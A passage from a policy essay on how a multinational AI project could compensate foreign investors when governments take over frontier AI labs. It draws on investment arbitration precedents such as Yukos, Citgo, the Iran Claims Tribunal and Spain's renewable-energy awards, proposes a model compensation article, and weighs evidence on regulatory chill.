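In November 1992 the balance fell to about $254 million, and Iran stopped topping it up. Iran later argued that the two remaining private claims were worth no more than $62 million before interest. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000) found Iran in breach because the governments had chosen a fixed minimum, though they could have agreed on a guarantee that shrank as claims were paid. The tribunal did not order Iran to pay, saying it expected Iran to comply. Drafters of an AI treaty could avoid this dispute by linking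 the minimum to the value of the unpaid claims.

They should also keep disputes between governments out of the commission. *Hague Tribunal Claims Could Be Iran's Last Bargaining Chip* (Smyth, 2026) reports that the tribunal is still deciding Iran's own claims against the United States, which may be worth tens of billions of dollars.

Dames & Moore, an engineering company that Iran owed about $3.4 million for work on a planned nuclear plant, challenged the president's power to move its claim. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). The court found that an emergency statute let the president cancel the attachments. No statute clearly covered the suspension of lawsuits, but the court upheld it because Congress had long accepted that presidents settle such claims. The court also relied on the company's access to the new tribunal.

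The court left open whether suspending a claim could be a taking that required compensation. The government settled small claims in 1990, and some of their owners later sued on that ground. A federal appeals court rejected their case in 1997. An investor whose government settles a claim for too little may therefore have no remedy at home, at least in the United States.

The Accords are the best model for a joint project because they replaced one route to compensation with another. But the United States already held Iran's money, so it could make Iran fund the account. Nobody would hold State A's money, so investors would need State A and its partners to pay into a fund before the takeover.

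### Investors from countries outside the project

The founding treaty would not bind Fund D's home state, which has not signed it, so Fund D could still take A to arbitration.

Sweden's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to five investors, four from EU countries and one from Switzerland, who had lost a case against Poland under the Energy Charter Treaty. Its *In a case concerning the invalidity of an arbitral award* explains that the award was invalid only for the four EU investors. The award still bound the Swiss investor, whose claim the tribunal had rejected, but the same rule would preserve an award that a non-EU investor had won.

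A could still withdraw from its treaty with Fund D's home state without that state's agreement. A sunset clause would normally protect Fund D, but the US trade agreements with Singapore and South Korea have no such clause for investments, and either side can leave with about six months' notice. If the United States gave notice on 1 January and took GIC's shares two weeks later, the agreement with Singapore could end before GIC had completed the usual six-month wait to start a case.

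A tribunal might refuse to let the United States benefit from such an obvious manoeuvre, and Singapore could still accuse the United States of a breach committed while the agreement was in force. But GIC could not be sure that a tribunal would hear its claim. Singapore would be wise to ask for a sunset clause while its relations with Washington are good.

### Buying the labs by agreement

The founders could avoid most of these problems by acquiring what they need without compulsion.

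**A tender offer** is a public offer to buy shares at a stated price. If the project offered 20% above the market price for the lab in the worked example, the lab would cost $600 billion. Fund B would receive $36 billion and Fund D $12 billion. Some shareholders might refuse, hoping for a better offer, but company law often lets a buyer with enough support force the rest to sell at a fair price. Such a forced sale would not normally be expropriation, because a private buyer could do the same.

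At Anthropic, foreign funds would have little power to block a sale. The project would mainly have to persuade the board and the founders.

If A announced a training ban and then offered to buy the lab's shares at the depressed price, investors could argue that they had sold under pressure. The project should make its offer before A announces the ban, or set a price that excludes the ban's effect.

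**Paying investors in project shares** would save cash, but MacAskill's plan leaves only 23% of the project's equity for outside buyers. If the project were worth $2 trillion, that stake would be worth $460 billion, not quite enough for the lab in the example and far less than Anthropic's value alone. The project would also have to offer some cash, or the founders would have to give up some of their own shares.

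**A development contract**, as in MacAskill's plan, would leave the lab privately owned. The project would own the new models, but under Forethought's draft the members could transfer intellectual property and the right to commercialise it to a private company. Promising these rights would make the contract more attractive to investors.

The project could pay the losing labs to stop large training runs, or divide the work among several labs. Either option would be cheaper than buying all the labs, but a lab that refused would still face the ban, and its foreign shareholders could still bring claims.

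### A model compensation article

Because some owners will refuse any offer, the founding treaty would still need rules for compulsory takeovers. In plain words, a compensation article could provide:

1. A member that takes a lab's shares or assets for the project pays every owner fair market value, whatever the owner's nationality. The price ignores any change caused by news of the project.
2. If the project's training ban destroys most of a lab's value, its owners may claim under this article, even if the ban would not count as expropriation.
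3. An independent panel values the lab within six months. Owners receive half of a provisional valuation within 30 days, and market interest on the rest.
4. Before the project receives any shares, weights or chips, the members pay a quarter of the estimated compensation into a fund outside the host state. They keep the fund at that level until the unpaid claims are worth less, and then at the value of those claims.
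5. The members share the cost in proportion to their equity. A member that pays more than its share can recover the difference from the others.
6. A claims commission decides disputes about ownership and value. Investors from any country have one year to file, and the commission's awards are final.
7. An investor that accepts full payment gives up its other claims over the takeover. An investor from a non-member country may refuse and use its own treaty, but it cannot recover the same loss twice.
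8. Members suspend arbitration under their treaties with each other for losses this article covers, but only while the commission is working and the fund is at the required level. Cases already filed continue.

For the $500 billion lab, the members would have to deposit $125 billion before the project received anything. State A, with 52% of the equity, would pay $65 billion of that. Governments would probably resist the second paragraph most, because under the police powers doctrine A might owe nothing for a ban. They could offer a lower fixed percentage for losses from a ban, but investors from outside the project would then have more reason to try arbitration.

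Company C would gain the most, because it would receive $50 billion without treaty protection and without suing in A's courts. Fund B would exchange its right to arbitrate for a secured claim to the same $30 billion. Fund D could refuse the $10 billion and start a case, but it would have little reason to unless it expected a tribunal to value the lab much more highly.

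## Enforcing awards, and what states have done in practice

Suppose a tribunal orders State A to pay Fund D $12.8 billion. Tribunals cannot seize assets themselves, so if A refuses to pay, Fund D must find assets that A owns in a country whose courts let creditors take them. Fund D would almost certainly be seeking money rather than the return of its shares, because the ICSID Convention requires national courts to enforce only the financial part of an award.

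### From award to payment

About 160 states belong to the ICSID convention. Collecting an award under it takes three steps:

1. The losing side has 120 days to ask a new committee to annul the award on narrow grounds, such as a serious procedural failure. The committee can suspend payment while it decides. ConocoPhillips waited almost six years for its committee to reject Venezuela's request.
2. The investor takes the award to a court in any member state. That court must treat it as a final judgment of its own and cannot reconsider the merits.
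3. The investor looks for the debtor's property in that country and asks the court to seize it. The country's own law on state immunity applies at this point.

Awards from other tribunals, including those that use the UNCITRAL rules, depend for enforcement on the New York Convention of 1958, which has more than 170 parties. The debtor has more chances to resist these awards. Courts at the legal seat of the arbitration can annul them, and courts elsewhere can refuse to enforce them if, for example, there was no valid agreement to arbitrate or payment would violate public policy. China applies the convention only to commercial disputes, and its Supreme People's Court has excluded disputes between foreign investors and host governments.

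State immunity protects a government from lawsuits and, separately, its property from seizure. Courts usually hold that a state gave up its immunity from lawsuits by agreeing to arbitrate, but the immunity of its property is much harder to overcome. That immunity covers embassies, military equipment and most central bank reserves, but generally not property that a state uses for business. In 2012 a subsidiary of Elliott, an American hedge fund with unpaid Argentine bonds, persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine navy training ship. An international maritime tribunal ordered Ghana to release it that December.

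If State A is the United States, Fund D's best hope is that the government pays voluntarily. Congress has set up a standing fund to pay court judgments against the federal government. But no investor is known to have won damages from the United States in a treaty arbitration, so nobody knows how the government would respond to an award of this size.

### What a creditor could take from the project

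An award against A can normally be enforced only against A's own property. If the joint project is a separate organisation that owns its data centres, Fund D would have to persuade a court that the project was in substance part of A. A's 52% of the votes would hardly be enough without evidence that A ignored the other members and ran the project as a government department.

**Data centres** that A owned directly would be easier to seize, provided they were abroad and did commercial work. A court would probably protect a data centre that A used for military projects or safety research, but one that rented computing power to companies would be vulnerable. Seizing one that did both kinds of work would involve years of litigation.

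Model weights would be a poor target for enforcement. A would describe them as a security asset, and a court would have to sell them without letting anyone leak or copy them. If A had taken the lab because its models were dangerous, few judges would want to auction them.

**Revenue** is the most promising target. A court can order a debtor's customers to pay the creditor instead, so Fund D could look for foreign companies that owe A money for access to models. But in *SerVaas v. Rafidain Bank* (2012), the UK Supreme Court held that the commercial origin of a debt owed to Iraq did not matter. The court looked instead at how Iraq intended to use the money, which was for a public development fund. A could make the same argument about income it had set aside for AI safety.

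Fund D could also try to intercept A's share of the project's profits. If the project distributed $30 billion in a year, A's 52% would be $15.6 billion, more than Fund D's whole award. The founding treaty could prevent this, at least in the courts of member states, by making such payments immune from seizure.

### Yukos and Russia

The Yukos shareholders have been trying to collect their arbitration award since 2014, and Russia has paid them nothing. The arbitration was seated in the Netherlands, where one court annulled the award in 2016 and another restored it in 2020. Russia lost its last Dutch challenge in 2025. In March 2026, London's High Court confirmed that state immunity did not prevent the shareholders from enforcing the award in England. With interest, the award had passed $65 billion, according to Коммерсантъ's *Английский суд признал решение Гаагского арбитража по делу ЮКОСа*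 (2026).

Russia appealed. In October the Court of Appeal ordered Russia to put up nearly £1 million in security, citing a "real risk" that it would not pay if it lost (Law360, *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*). The American case is slower. Law360's *Pause Mulled In $50B Yukos, Russia Award Case* reports that a federal court in Washington was considering whether to wait for an appeals court to decide the same legal issue in another case.

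The largest target is the roughly €190 billion of Russian central bank assets frozen at Euroclear, the Belgian securities depository. ПРАЙМ's *Экс-акционеры ЮКОСа требуют российские активы в Euroclear* (2026) reports that two of the shareholder companies, Hulley Enterprises and Veteran Petroleum, have asked Belgian courts to let them collect from Russian assets there. They have to overcome central bank immunity and EU sanctions, and European governments have their own plans for the money. Life.ru's *Суд ЕС не пустил экс-акционеров ЮКОСа в процесс по иску ЦБ РФ* (2026) reports that an EU court has refused to let them join the Bank of Russia's lawsuit over the freeze.

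Creditors who cannot reach those reserves may find little else to seize, as in Finland. Creditors with three awards are seeking more than €25 billion there from Russia and Gazprom, its state gas company. Naftogaz, which is owed €4.9 billion, has secured the seizure of property worth just over €35 million, or 0.7% of its claim, mostly in real estate. The Finnish broadcaster Yle, cited in Коммерсантъ's *Yle сообщила о попытках взыскать с РФ и «Газпрома» в Финляндии* (2026), expects the creditors to go without most of their money.

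### Venezuela and the sale of Citgo's parent

Venezuela's creditors have pursued Citgo, an American oil refiner that belongs to PDVSA, the Venezuelan state oil company. Crystallex, a Canadian mining company, won an award of about $1.2 billion against Venezuela in 2016 over a gold mine. PDVSA was legally separate from Venezuela, but in 2018 a Delaware judge, Leonard Stark, found that the government controlled it so completely that Crystallex could pursue its property. Crystallex seized the shares in Citgo's American parent, and other creditors then made claims that rank behind it.

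Their claims totaled about $19 billion (The Maritime Executive's *Court paves way for sale of Venezuelan owned refiner Citgo*). In November 2025, after eight years of litigation, Stark accepted a $5.89 billion bid from Amber Energy, an affiliate of Elliott, which had pursued the Argentine ship (Bloomberg Law's *Elliott Affiliate’s $6 Billion Citgo-Shares Bid Wins Auction* (2025)). The court's adviser had valued Citgo at about $13 billion, and Venezuela had valued it at more than $18 billion (BIC Magazine's *US judge approves bid from elliott affiliate for citgo*).

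Part of the gap came from a rival claim by holders of PDVSA bonds due in 2020, who have 50.1% of Citgo's shares as security. Argus Media reports that Amber agreed separately to settle with most of them for $2.13 billion. A federal appeals court upheld the bonds, which are worth nearly $3 billion, in October 2026, according to Law360's *2nd Circuit Rejects Venezuela's Bid To Void $3B In Bonds*.

The sale still needs a licence from the US Treasury. Early in the year, days after the United States removed President Nicolás Maduro, Blum (2026), in *Paul Singer’s Elliott positioned to win Venezuela’s forced sale of Citgo Petroleum*, described Amber as poised to complete it. But the Treasury has kept tight control of Citgo. It blocked the new Venezuelan leadership's attempt to replace the company's board (Mason, 2026, *Venezuela*) and extended its ban on enforcement by the bondholders to 18 December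 2026 (Farnetano, 2026, *OFAC frena embargo de Citgo hasta el 18 de diciembre de 2026*).

Venezuela has appealed against the sale, alleging an appearance of bias, though the appeal judges seemed sceptical at an October hearing (Law360, *3rd Circ. Questions Claims Of Bias In $6B Citgo Sale*). On 30 November Gold Reserve, another mining company with an unpaid award, asked the Delaware court to cancel the sale and reopen the bidding, citing Citgo's recovery and a $12.13 billion bid, more than twice Amber's price (Mann 2026, *Miner Asks US Court to Reopen Citgo Auction*). The delay has made the asset more valuable, but Crystallex is still waiting for the sale ten years after its award.

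ConocoPhillips has done little better with larger awards. Besides its $8.5 billion ICSID award (corrected from $8.7 billion), it holds contract awards of about $2 billion and $33 million against PDVSA and its affiliates. By 30 June 2026 it had received about $795 million, all of it for the $2 billion award, according to its *2026 Q2 10-Q* (2026). That is under 8% of the three awards' total, even before interest.

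*US returns over $12 billion in oil proceeds to Venezuela* (Lee and Goodman 2026) reports that a US-managed account took in $12.26 billion from Venezuelan exports in the first nine months of 2026, and that the United States returned almost all of it to Venezuela. A presidential order in January had protected these revenues from creditors. An American company with a final ICSID award thus went unpaid while its own government controlled more than the award's original value. The US government had given priority to Venezuela's recovery. Fund B's home state could make a similar choice if it cared more about the joint project than about Fund B.

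### Spain and the renewable-energy awards

Spain is a more troubling precedent for investors, because it is a democracy that can easily afford to pay. It cut subsidies for solar and wind power between 2010 and 2014, and foreign investors brought about fifty cases, mostly under the Energy Charter Treaty. By 2025 Spain owed roughly €1.5 billion before interest and had not voluntarily paid most of it.

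Courts in Australia, England and the United States rejected Spain's immunity arguments, but those rulings only allowed creditors to start looking for assets. In Belgium, creditors obtained a freeze on air-traffic charges that Eurocontrol, an international organisation, collected for Spain. One creditor, which had bought a Japanese company's award, reportedly collected about €32 million in 2025. A similar order could reach profits that the AI project owed State A, unless the project had stronger immunity.

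Spain's best argument for not paying is that EU law forbids it. In March 2025 the European Commission decided that paying a €101 million award to Antin, an infrastructure investor, would be illegal state aid. Investors reply that Spain cannot escape its obligations under one treaty by citing another, and courts outside the EU have mostly agreed. Members of a joint project could create the same conflict if their founding treaty barred them from paying certain awards. Fund D would then have to look for A's assets in countries outside the project.

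### Repsol's settlement with Argentina

In 2012 Argentina expropriated 51% of YPF, its largest oil company, from the Spanish company Repsol. Repsol claimed $10.5 billion and started an ICSID case, but it never obtained an award. In 2014 it accepted Argentine government bonds with a market value of about $5 billion and dropped its claims. It sold the bonds within weeks.

Repsol received less than half of what it had asked for, but it got the money two years after the expropriation. Argentina needed foreign companies to help develop Vaca Muerta, an enormous shale field, and Repsol had threatened to sue any company that joined YPF there. The arbitration gave Repsol a claim it could drop in return for payment, but Argentina's need for investors probably did more to produce an offer.

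Pakistan also settled the Reko Diq dispute instead of paying $5.8 billion. Under a 2022 agreement, Barrick took half of a revived mining project and Antofagasta left with $900 million. The parties to a joint AI project that needed foreign chips or capital might have similar reasons to compromise.

### The United States and Iran's assets

In *Certain Iranian Assets* (2023), the International Court of Justice held that the United States had expropriated some Iranian companies' property and treated those companies unreasonably. American courts had used Iranian companies' frozen assets to pay people with terrorism judgments against Iran. Iran sued under a 1955 treaty much like the one between Japan and the United States.

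Iran lost the most valuable part of its case when the court decided it had no jurisdiction over about $1.75 billion belonging to Iran's central bank. The treaty protected companies, and the court found that the bank had been acting as a sovereign. The court gave the two governments 24 months to agree on compensation for the rest, after which either government could request a ruling on the amount. That period ended in March 2025 without any known agreement or payment.

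The judgment would help Japan if it ever sued the United States over SoftBank's shares, but the American response would discourage Japan from suing. The United States announced in 2018 that it was leaving the 1955 treaty. A private company also cannot use an ICJ judgment to have assets seized. Only the UN Security Council can order measures to enforce the judgment, and the United States has a veto there.

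### China's retaliation over Nexperia

China's export controls had much more effect in the Nexperia dispute than Wingtech's notice of a treaty claim, which neither brought Nexperia's chips back into European car factories nor made the Dutch minister retreat. On 4 October 2025, a few days after the Dutch order, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which finished about 70% of its chips. Carmakers soon warned of shortages, and some cut production. China began granting exemptions in November, and the Netherlands suspended its order on 19 November.

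Wingtech could also sue in China, where the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets Chinese companies sue anyone who carries out discriminatory foreign measures against them. A lawsuit under this law in Dongguan, where Nexperia has its main Chinese plant, led to an asset freeze. Such a freeze gives a claimant security before the case is decided, whereas Wingtech's treaty claim had not yet reached a tribunal.

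Neither form of pressure restored Wingtech's control, because the Dutch court's measures remained in place. Retaliation also harmed Nexperia, which Wingtech still legally owned. Retaliation works best for investors whose governments control something the host state needs. South Korea might have that leverage, since Samsung and SK hynix make much of the advanced memory that AI chips require, but Singapore would have a harder time.

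In a 2018 study of more than 200 disputes involving American investors in developing countries, the political scientists Geoffrey Gertz, Srividya Jandhyala and Lauge Poulsen found that American diplomats were about as likely to intervene where a treaty gave investors access to arbitration as where it did not. Investors may bring their hardest cases to the embassy, but the study gives little support to the claim, often made by supporters of investment treaties, that arbitration keeps governments out of such disputes.

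### How often states pay

In 2020, the arbitration lawyers Emmanuel Gaillard and Ilija Mitrev Penusliski reviewed the public evidence on compliance with awards and concluded that states usually pay or settle. This is plausible, but the evidence is incomplete because many settlements are secret, and an investor who accepts half the money after five years may be counted as a success. Gaillard had represented the Yukos shareholders, which gave him little reason to overstate how well states comply.

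A count of awards also doesn't show how the money is distributed. The four largest known treaty awards, in the Yukos, ConocoPhillips, Tethyan and Naftogaz cases, came to about $70 billion, and no state has paid any of them in full. The best counterexample is Ecuador, which paid Occidental, an American oil company, about $980 million in 2016. Fund D's $12.8 billion would be more than ten times that amount.

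These four cases are a poor guide to what the United States or Britain would do, because Russia, Venezuela and Pakistan were either hostile to the claimants or short of money. Political hostility can also affect whether other states pay. Ukraine says its own law forbids it to pay the $173 million it owes the Russian oil company Tatneft, according to Law360's *Ukraine Says Tatneft Appeal Over $173M Stay Should Be Axed*. A democracy at war might well refuse to compensate a shareholder from an enemy country for an expropriated AI lab.

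### Whether treaties reduced expropriation

Governments expropriate foreign companies much less often than they did fifty years ago. Michael Minor's 1994 study, which extended earlier counts by Stephen Kobrin, recorded 83 acts of expropriation in developing countries in 1975, one in 1985 and none from 1987 to 1992.

Treaties cannot explain most of that fall. UNCTAD counted 385 BITs at the end of 1989 and 1,857 ten years later, so expropriation had almost stopped before most of the treaties existed. By then many governments had already taken the mines and oilfields they wanted, and the debt crisis of the 1980s had made them eager for foreign money. When oil prices rose in the 2000s, Venezuela and Bolivia nationalised companies again despite their treaties.

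The count gives the takeover of a small factory the same weight as the takeover of a national oil industry, and it largely omits the gradual, indirect measures that now produce most claims. It also cannot show how many takeovers governments considered but dropped because of a treaty.

Many governments may not have considered their treaties at all. Poulsen and the economist Emma Aisbett found in 2013 that developing countries typically became more cautious about signing bilateral investment treaties only after an investor had brought a claim against them. A treaty has little effect on officials who have forgotten it. The founders of a joint project would know about its treaty, since they would have lawyers drafting it.

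### Regulatory chill

Critics worry about the opposite problem, "regulatory chill", in which a government weakens, delays or abandons a good regulation because it fears a claim. The clearest example is tobacco. New Zealand announced in February 2013 that it would require plain cigarette packaging, but said it would wait until the legal challenges to Australia's law were resolved. It passed its own law in September 2016, nine months after Philip Morris lost its arbitration against Australia.

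Britain and Ireland approved plain packaging in March 2015, while the case was still pending. Australia kept its law throughout, though defending it cost nearly A$24 million, of which it recovered about half.

In 2020, the political scientist Carolina Moehlecke looked for this effect by comparing when governments across countries adopted anti-smoking policies. She found that they were slower to introduce the kinds that Philip Morris was challenging elsewhere. This is some of the best evidence for chill, because it measures what governments did rather than what they said. But it concerns a few disputes brought by one unusually determined company. Governments also had to worry about a separate challenge at the World Trade Organization, and tobacco companies were lobbying hard.

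Interview studies in Canada give mixed evidence of regulatory chill. Gus Van Harten and Dayna Scott interviewed about fifty people with inside knowledge of Ontario's government and reported in 2016 that ministries had begun checking environmental proposals for trade and investment risks. Christine Côté's 2014 doctoral research on Canadian health, safety and environmental rules found no clear evidence of chill, and many of the regulators she studied knew little about investment arbitration. Officials may not admit that a threat changed their minds. When a legal check stops a discriminatory rule, the treaty is working as intended.

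An AI training ban would be a much harder test than cigarette packaging. If A's lawyers warned that a ban might cost $40 billion, ministers could raise the computing threshold or wait for more evidence. The delay would reassure Fund B, but it could be disastrous if the lab's next model was dangerous.

### Business power and the price of capital

The political objection to investment treaties is that only investors can sue under them. Fund D can challenge A's ban before arbitrators it helps to choose, but someone harmed by the lab's models cannot use the treaty to challenge A's failure to regulate. A large investor can also afford a long case more easily than a poor host state can, so even a weak claim may serve as a threat.

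Defenders answer that investors charge for political risk. Suppose an investor wants a 10% return on a safe investment, but thinks there is a 2% chance each year that the government will take everything without paying. The investor needs a return of about 12.2% in years without a seizure, because 1.10 ÷ 0.98 is roughly 1.122. On $50 billion of new capital, the difference costs the company about $1.1 billion a year. A promise of full compensation would remove this cost if investors believed it.

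Investors seem to notice when governments break these promises. Todd Allee and Clint Peinhardt found in 2011 that countries with bilateral investment treaties attracted more foreign investment, but that the benefit disappeared when investors brought ICSID cases against them, especially if the country lost. Cause and effect are hard to separate in such studies, because governments often sign treaties while making other reforms that investors like. In 2021 Josef Brada, Zdenek Drabek and Ichiro Iwasaki combined more than 2,000 estimates from 74 studies and concluded that the average effect of treaties on foreign investment was close to zero.

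That result concerns the amount of investment rather than the cost of capital, and an average can hide countries where treaties matter. But investments in AI fit it well. SoftBank and MGX invested in American labs without treaty protection, as Microsoft did in data centres in the UAE. They presumably trusted the local courts or expected profits large enough to justify the risk. For frontier AI, the claim that investment treaties make foreign capital affordable looks weak, at least in countries that investors already trust. There is better evidence for the critics' fear that treaties deter regulation, though most of it comes from tobacco regulation.
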